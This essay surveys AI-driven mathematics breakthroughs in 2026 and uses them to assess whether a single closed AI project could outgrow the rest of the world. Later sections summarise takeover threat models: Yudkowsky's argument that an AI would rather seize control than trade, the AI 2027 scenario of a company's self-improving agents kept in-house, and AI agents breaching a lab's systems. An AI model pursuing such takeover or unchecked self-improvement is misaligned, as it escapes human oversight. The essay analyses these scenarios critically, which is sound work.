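The most widely known AI results in mathematics in 2025 were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert could have got any one of the results in a few months.

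By the start of August 2026, OpenAI had announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), on problems whose main result had not improved for at least a decade. It put the cost of each advance at less than $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours (about a hundred years of combined working time) and found a flow that blows up when a smooth outside force acts on it.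 A computer has checked the proof.

Human mathematicians had already done groundwork. Quanta Magazine describes how Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer models in 2013 to look for a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Their simulated fluid was inside a cylinder, whose boundary helped produce the blow-up. Other mathematicians had tried adding outside forces that were not smooth, which the prize problem doesn't allow.

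Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took more than published work, adopting the pair's method after hearing about it. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced its model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins were circulating before the announcement.

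Outsiders can't settle this from what the two camps have published, but neither version is encouraging for a project that hopes to keep a lead. If Buckmaster is right, word of an unpublished idea was enough for a rival with more computers to finish first. Even a rumour that a method looks promising is valuable, much as the Soviet government learned from Hiroshima that a bomb could be built. If OpenAI is right, two groups reached the same method independently, as happened with public-key cryptography.

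Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working, and on 20 November they announced what Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls a stronger solution than OpenAI's. OpenAI's result had been the best for 73 days. In Buckmaster and Alpöge's solution, the fluid blows up without any outside force. They relied heavily on AI, and with Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations.

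### Hundreds of problems in a day

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, comprised 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI considered 63 percent of the problems fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27 percent. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so it released papers on roughly one in eleven.

People did little of the work at this stage. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of computing on the company's ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues guess very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, all 4,000 attempts together would have cost between $400,000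 and $4 million. A small team could raise that much, but would find it harder to raise the money to build the model.

A computer had checked complete proofs for 42 percent of the problems in the release. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in advanced mathematics. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) catalogues the computer science papers and related work, with topics ranging from faster ways of multiplying matrices to colourings of the plane. It quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unchecked results "could have issues".

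Many of the ideas the model used came from mathematicians. One of them, Roman Sauer, has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a different kind of object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. The model had applied a published idea to problems where its inventor had not thought of using it.

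The result that surprised mathematicians most concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spread out. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that they all lie on the strip's centre line. Until October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver at each edge of the strip that narrows towards nothing. OpenAI's model proved there are none in the outer eighth on either side.

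The proof is 199 pages long. It introduces a new tool for sifting numbers, but the paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it took more than a routine prompt. People then had to work out what the model had done. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

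### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the same day as the new result on fluids. He had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints part of Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each did.

Alpöge says he set them on the path of combining two quite different ideas that appear together in a simplified problem, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him and made dozens of suggestions that astonished him. The argument derives from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on an easier relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov's version counts how many times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed a substitute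 built from a very long chain of transformations.

Anthropic had already tried the problem in August, when an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reported that the model did raise the known minimum proportion of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. It drew on decades of earlier research.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, also contributed. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, when he and Claude had a proof of a more general hypothesis. The most famous proof of the year thus came 41 days after a rival's publication, and Anthropic's lead on it before the announcement was four days. Hanson expected competitors to borrow from each other in this way. But a project that publishes nothing could also have read OpenAI's paper, as Yudkowsky's basement team planned to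 do.

Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had exceeded 250,000 pages. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

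Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how outsiders confirmed the proof within a day. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Alpöge's code also builds directly on Mathlib, so people outside Anthropic supplied both its foundations and the means of checking it.

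### Four more problems

An Anthropic model refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had used for years to argue that certain tasks can't be done much faster. The assumptions concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero (3SUM) and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network (APSP). *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the model's proof. For 3SUM on a list of *n* numbers, the running time falls from about *n*² to about *n*^1.9992. With a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 percent before overheads. The result matters because many other arguments assumed that no such saving was possible.

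On 24 November OpenAI released AI solutions to two optimization problems, which Huiberts (2026) discusses in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The first problem concerns linear programming, which means finding the best plan when every limit and goal is a simple sum, as when a factory divides its materials among products. The AI found an efficient method whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. It also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. Francisco Santos had disproved an earlier, stronger form of the conjecture in 2010.

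On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every well-behaved linear transformation of an infinite-dimensional space called Hilbert space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. Claude built a transformation that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument, that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and that it passed computer checks. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built similar counterexamples decades earlier, but in other kinds of space.

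### What share the two companies produced

Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. In its October paper, OpenAI argues that none can, relying on two other new papers from the same release. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) adds Anthropic's solution to what computer scientists, since the late 1970s, have seen as a warm-up for their most famous open question, P versus NP.

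| Result | Released in 2026 | Company whose AI or staff found it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids can blow up under a smooth force | 8 September | OpenAI |
| Faster 3SUM and shortest routes | 5 October | Anthropic |
| No zeta zeros in the outer quarter of the strip | 6 October | OpenAI |
| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | 6 October | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Anthropic |
| Fluids can blow up with no outside force | 20 November | Anthropic, with academics |
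| Warm-up for P versus NP | 23 November | Anthropic |
| Linear programming | 24 November | OpenAI |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | 24 November | OpenAI |
| Invariant subspace problem | 2 December | Anthropic |

The two companies had a hand in all ten results, but this is less remarkable than it would be if the list had been drawn up in advance, because these results made news for being found by AI. Mathematicians publish thousands of papers a month, and a theorem that only a few specialists need may never make such a list.

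A list that doesn't depend on headlines gives a lower figure. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks unsolved problems by importance, and Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 500 in OpenAI's October release. That is 18 percent of the list from one company in one day, though some of the 90 may be solved only in special cases. Language models ranked the problems by comparing them in pairs, and ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus. Models may favour problems that people have written a lot about.

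Deciding whom to credit is also hard. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own list of open problems, now labels some solutions "human + AI" because people directed the AI step by step. The Riemann proof was produced this way, so crediting it to Anthropic alone leaves out much of what Alpöge did. Nobody knows how far Claude would have got with someone less expert.

By the arithmetic for isolated firms, a company that produces half of a field's useful new knowledge can cut itself off and still keep pace with everyone else. Each company produced half of this list. On the available evidence, neither produces close to half of all useful new mathematics, but no other laboratory in this history has come closer to producing half of the useful new knowledge in a whole science.

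But neither company stayed ahead for long. OpenAI's advance on the zeta function came 45 days before Alpöge announced the full hypothesis, a shorter lead than it had on fluids. Without the other, either company would have looked very much like Yudkowsky's runaway project, at least in mathematics.

### Why mathematics suits a closed project

Mathematicians don't need raw materials or parts, and they don't have to wait for experiments, so a company with enough computers can do all of the work in-house. It has to buy the computers from outside, but it needs to buy them only once to work on thousands of problems.

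The answers can also be checked. A proof checker lets a model try many times and keep only what works, which is why OpenAI could tolerate failing on nine tenths of its problems. Checking also helps a closed team catch mistakes that outsiders would otherwise have to find. A 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared on the day Alpöge released his proof, and readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

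Finally, mathematicians have written most of their knowledge down. A new engineer has to learn from colleagues which machines are unreliable, but Claude could find fifty years of number theory in print. Hanson's objection that a basement lacks the world's content therefore has little force here. Once a company has copied this library, it depends on outsiders only for whatever new mathematics they produce. Every competitor that can afford a comparable model benefits from the same copying.

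djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, compares mathematicians now with Go professionals after AlphaGo, and points out a difference. Go players can go on competing with each other however strong the machines become, but mathematics is cumulative, and a proved theorem stays proved. For the company that proves it, this means that publication gives the result to everybody permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly given away the theorems and kept the models that found them.

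The theorems have not made either company powerful. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some uses to follow once people understood the new ideas. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, worried about the method, arguing that whatever proved the Riemann hypothesis should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. That is plausible for tasks that resemble proofs, but many valuable tasks have no such test.

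### Research without a proof checker

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own research and had people grade the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), published three days before the Riemann proof, reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

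The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They had trouble telling which findings mattered, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Using a proof checker would hide these weaknesses, because the mathematician who picks the problem has already decided what matters, and the checker rejects a bad first attempt. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor.

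Epoch tested publicly available models, while unreleased models produced most of the mathematics, so part of the contrast may come from a difference in the models' strength. The tasks also came from a single organization whose staff know exactly what they want. Still, a team trying to outgrow the economy would have to do a lot of work like Epoch's, where someone has to judge what is worth finding out.

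Biology is an intermediate case. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes. Here too, the agents relied on public data, since other scientists had collected and sequenced the DNA.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN, 2026). Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them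 (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

Buckmaster's complaint against OpenAI raised the same issue. Unlike the isolated team in Yudkowsky's basement scenario, these companies sell a service into which scientists type their unpublished ideas. If a company learned from those ideas, it would gain the kind of private knowledge that Hanson thought a secretive team would lack. Both companies deny having done so in these cases, and outsiders can't easily check.

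The enzyme finding is also limited to what the databases contain. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. Somebody has to make the enzymes and test them in a laboratory to find out.

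## Today's AI companies: what they buy from the world and how long they lead

OpenAI and Anthropic can do mathematics almost entirely in-house, but neither can make a computer. The companies that build the most capable AI depend on suppliers in several countries, and their competitors are rarely more than a few months behind.

### What a leading developer buys

The United States has the leading AI developers but could not equip them by itself. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train AI models, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest patterns on its chips with extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Google designs its own AI chips but also relies on TSMC to manufacture them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman finds that most of the money spent on American data centres pays for imports.

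A developer also can't stock up once and then stop buying. Epoch AI estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. A company that began that year with a tenth of the total and bought nothing more would have ended it with about 2 percent.

The chips also need a lot of electricity. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, whose computers could draw 946 megawatts. Running at full power for a year, they would use about 8.3 terawatt-hours. That is less than 2 percent of the roughly 485 terawatt-hours that all the world's data centres used in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. Colossus 2's share of the world's AI computing is larger, because many data centres do other work, but it is probably still less than a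 tenth. According to the agency's latest outlook, delays in grid connections and shortages of memory chips and power equipment are holding back new sites.

Developers train language models mostly on text that other people wrote. They hire researchers trained by universities or competitors, and they rely on investors to pay for computers long before customers do.

The world spends roughly $3 trillion a year on research and development. Amazon, the largest corporate spender, reported about $89 billion for 2024, or 3 percent of the total, though its figure includes some of the cost of running its computers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research, or 0.17 percent. If each company's share of world innovation equaled its share of spending, Amazon would have to work about 32 times faster to keep up with the world on its own, and OpenAI about 600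 times faster. AI budgets have risen steeply since 2024, but a company still has to spend about $30 billion a year to reach 1 percent of the world total.

An AI developer's spending is a better guide to how much of other people's work it would have to replace if it cut itself off than to the quality of its ideas, because that work includes chip physics and power station engineering as well as AI design. Spending is a poor guide to the quality of ideas since, for example, the computing behind OpenAI's October release of mathematics probably cost no more than a few million dollars.

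### From separate species to a common design

In 2011 Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience that the leading AI projects wrote their own code and used very little of what other projects' programs had learned. In the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he said that AI projects "look a lot like species, which only share genes within a species". He thought a project that relied only on published work would not suffer the way a country would if it left the world economy, and he used this as evidence for his scenario of an AI outgrowing the world economy from a basement.

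Hanson thought this was a feature of young technologies. He said the inventors of the car did not have to match it to roads and filling stations, but once a car industry existed, the suppliers, manufacturers and repair shops had to fit together. He expected an economy of smart machines to develop similar standards. Yudkowsky still expected the first powerful AI to be a one-off prototype.

The next decade largely fit Hanson's view. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the *transformer*, a neural network design that computes how each word in a passage relates to the others. Nearly all leading language models use some version of it. Facebook gave away PyTorch, software that laboratories around the world use to build and train networks. An improvement to the transformer can help any company that learns of it, in work on speech and images as well as text.

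Yudkowsky did better when he argued in 2008 that it would be hard for AIs to trade what they had learned, because each would store its knowledge in its own way. Engineers can now connect a language model to a network that recognizes images, and they can sometimes merge two models by averaging the numbers inside them. But merging works mainly when both models began as the same partly trained network, and companies often train a major new model from scratch.

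Openness declined as the models became worth selling. OpenAI described GPT-3 in some detail in 2020. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware and training data, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. AI projects now look more like separate species again, but they have a recent common ancestor, so if a secret improvement gets out, a competitor can usually add it to its own model without much trouble.

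### Large ideas that needed large computers

Sharing would matter less if progress came from one or two great insights, since a single team might find them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still expected mostly small gains. He accepted that AlphaGo was a large step, but no larger than others in the history of computing. His view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky had guessed that building an AI would take about ten more insights the size of Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect.

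*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines why the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard has fallen. An earlier estimate was that better methods had cut it by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The researchers took a small transformer, undid later improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computing. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, made the small model only about eight times more efficient.

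They then trained transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing used. If that trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times more efficient at that scale. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger network and more text contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which gives every doubling equal weight, transformers and the new rule account for 88 percent of the total gain.

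This is the kind of evidence Hanson had asked for, and it favours Yudkowsky. The new figure is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or a long tail of small improvements might explain the difference. Even if small improvements explain the whole difference, the two large changes would still account for about 72 percent of the total.

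The figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than any commercial model has, and a small error in the trend would greatly change the result. The study also covers developments only up to 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

But big ideas did not help small teams much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a team with very little computing power, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the decade, while hardware improved about 32-fold. A small team might also fail to recognize a great idea, because the idea's benefits may be slight until someone tries it on a large computer.

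*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that work best on large computers because they had ever larger computers. In that case, a team with little hardware might have found different methods that suited it better. Byrnes expects a human-level system to need about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card, and his view depends on something like this being true.

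The same paper gives an extreme example of how hardware can hold back better methods. Let *T* be the computing used for training, *A* the quality of the methods, and *C* how capable the resulting AI is. Suppose that

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*.

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles the AI's capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer gets more computing. An AI that improved its own methods in a basement would then soon need more chips to become more capable. Nobody knows whether future methods will work like this, but the transformer did to some extent.

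The transformer did not give Google a lasting lead either. Google published it, and OpenAI built the best-known chatbot on it. By 2023 all eight researchers who invented the transformer had left Google.

### How many months the followers need

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress. Within eight days OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it.

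Companies outside this small group are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best *open-weight* models, whose trained networks anyone can download, trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the two estimates should be closer together, but they were calculated differently. This evidence can only narrow the lag to roughly three to seven months.

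The lag may have changed since, but Chinese companies are still releasing strong models. Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and made it available to download twelve days later. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic was using an unreleased version of Claude on the Riemann hypothesis in August, so its real lead over a follower may be longer than the gap between release dates. Followers' benchmark scores can also overstate their models' abilities, because followers know what the tests look like and can train for them.

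As Hanson pointed out, a lead of a given length is worth more when progress is faster. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model can complete half the time. In 2025 it estimated that this task length had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much longer the leader's tasks would be than the follower's. The last column uses the monthly doubling that Hanson once imagined for a whole economy.

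| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.8 times | 128 times |

If a company had stayed seven months ahead throughout, its advantage in task length would have nearly doubled. Being able to do tasks four times as long might allow a company to automate jobs that its rivals still need people for, though it does not make the company four times as rich or powerful.

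Followers may also catch up in fewer months as progress speeds up, since they can use AI in their own research. AI would help them rediscover a method faster, but it would help less if they were waiting for a power line or a shipment of chips.

### Copied answers and rented chips

One way to catch up is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower needs computers and a reasonably good model to start with, but it doesn't need to know how the stronger model works. The two models can have quite different designs because the knowledge passes between them as ordinary text. Yudkowsky missed this possibility in his 2008 argument about incompatible AIs.

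On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle how much distillation contributed, and the US official had an obvious interest in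 making the larger claim.

Rivals can also develop similar methods themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Just over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek credits a method that rewards a model for correct answers to problems a computer can check, and it published that method.

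Distillation can't take a follower far past the model it copies, and the follower has to wait until the leader sells that model. It also doesn't relieve a shortage of chips. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, so Chinese companies have rented time on them in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies.

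Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A company's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every year. The longer gap would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as good as it would have been with the access.

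Chinese suppliers can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders with much less hardware, which suggests that following takes considerably fewer resources than leading.

Ideas also leave with the people who had them, as they did when Engelbart's staff went to Xerox. Hackers can steal a company's work too. In October 2026 a security company, Cathedral, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than twelve hours and reached internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said it had not exposed source code or trained models, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the danger. A thief who got a trained model would have the leader's main product without repeating any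 of the training.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, is the company that most resembles Yudkowsky's basement. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They planned to build a safe superintelligence before selling anything else. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese AI news service, describes SSI as having one goal, one product and one plan, which it calls scaling "in peace". In two years SSI published no research, and its website offered little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for a job.

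According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), SSI has hired just over 50 people for its offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. It has raised about $7 billion, or roughly $140 million per employee. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product or revenue. Yudkowsky was right that a few researchers could raise money from people who weren't allowed to see their work.

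SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia, one of those investors, put money into SSI in July 2026 after gaining rare access to its secret research. The deal gives SSI about ten times as much computing power as before, on Nvidia's newest chips. Globes puts the investment at about $5 billion and predicts that much of it will return to Nvidia as payment for chips.

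Yudkowsky had said that his basement would have no windows, but SSI let the company that supplies most of its competitors see into its work. Before that, SSI had mainly used chips from Google, Reuters reported in April 2025. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor in SSI. SSI therefore depends for its hardware on companies that compete with it or supply its competitors. There is no sign that either supplier has passed on SSI's secrets, but a team that needs this much computing can't easily avoid working closely with its suppliers.

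Sutskever's plan relies more on new ideas than on size. In a November 2025 interview he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies improved their models mainly by making them larger. He thought AI was returning to research, because today's models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to new situations. Yet when the Nvidia deal was announced he said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". Even his company, which was founded to pursue new ideas, needed a very large computer to test them.

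Globes describes a rumour among AI experts in August that SSI had found a way for a model to keep learning after training by changing its own network as it reads. Current models keep new information in a temporary store that disappears when the conversation ends. Globes suggests that if the rumour is true, large companies would lose some of the advantage of their size. Martin Casado, a partner at an investment firm that had backed SSI, announced that he had access to what would be the year's most important new model, but didn't say whose it was.

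Another investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI would release its first model by about the end of August. No launch had been reported by early December. Outsiders have no results from which to judge whether SSI is ahead of everyone or well behind. Its investors know more, but they have billions of dollars invested in its success.

Gross, SSI's chief executive, left in 2025 for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Globes also reports that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. When SSI started, it promised to ignore such pressure, but its costs are now much higher.

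### Why developers sell

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organizations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. On 9 June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

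*AISN #77*, an AI safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. The government also had OpenAI limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. The developers could still use their own models while ordinary customers waited.

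The main reason to sell is that keeping up with competitors is expensive. To keep a tenth of the world's capacity for AI agents in the year to mid-2026, a company had to add 3.6 times as much as it already had. Customers can help pay for that, and investors pay for the rest because they expect more customers. Customers also find faults that a small staff would miss, as Hanson expected of any tool with many users.

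Competition gives developers another reason to release their models. If a rival will have an equally good model in four months, a company that withholds its own until then loses the whole period in which it could have charged extra for having the best one. Withholding the model does stop others from distilling it, since they can't query it, but the rival may well be working from its own ideas anyway.

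Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would rather take over the universe than trade also suggests when a developer should refuse to sell. In a 2013 paper that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he described an agent that could either sell a discovery for a billion dollars or use it to take over within five seconds. An ordinary company faces a less extreme version of this choice, and should sell its best model only if customers will pay more than the company could gain by keeping the model to itself.

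By that test, the leading developers don't yet seem to believe they have a discovery worth hiding from everyone. But they do hold back their strongest models for a time, and they have to divide a limited supply of chips between paying customers and their own research. As models become able to do more of that research, each chip becomes more valuable to the developer, which then has less reason to rent it to anyone else.

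## AI that does its developer's research

The main reason to think AI could change what one project can do alone is that a company whose AI can do research makes its own researchers. It can run more copies of the AI whenever it has spare chips, and each improvement to the AI improves every copy. Engelbart's tools helped his programmers work faster, but he still had to hire every programmer from outside. Yudkowsky had this difference in mind in 2008 when he made an exception for a tool that "was itself a mind".

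### OpenBrain

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story, meant as a serious forecast, about a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses each AI it trains to help develop the next. For each stage, it estimates how much faster the company finds better methods than its staff would without AI.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Speed of progress in methods |
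|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| End of 2026 | Improved Agent-1 | 2 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| Mid-2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

These multipliers include the time that experiments take. They leave out the gains from using more computers, which in the scenario account for about half of all AI progress.

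OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors match its previous model, but it keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research. It is still far larger than a small team in a basement. In 2026 it earns $35 billion and spends $40 billion on computing. Its data centres draw up to 6 gigawatts, more than six times as much as Colossus 2. It also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and trains its AI on the recordings.

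OpenBrain also needs the government. It sells services to the Defense Department and briefs officials on Agent-2, partly because only the government could stop the company. The president considers nationalizing OpenBrain but decides against it for now. After Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on the thieves.

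In the story, other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. The leading Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026 and is losing ground because its AI is less help with research. The theft of Agent-2 changes this because the stolen model can do research itself, whereas plans for the atomic bomb were useful only to a country that had physicists to follow them. The thieves still need chips to run the model, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing.

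If AI makes research fifty times faster, a rival six months behind is missing research that would have taken 25 years at the old pace. The gap would be smaller if good ideas ran out. *AI 2027* gives an example in which ordinary research would reach its limits after five to ten years. An AI that made research a hundred times faster would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. Rivals could reach them some months later, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

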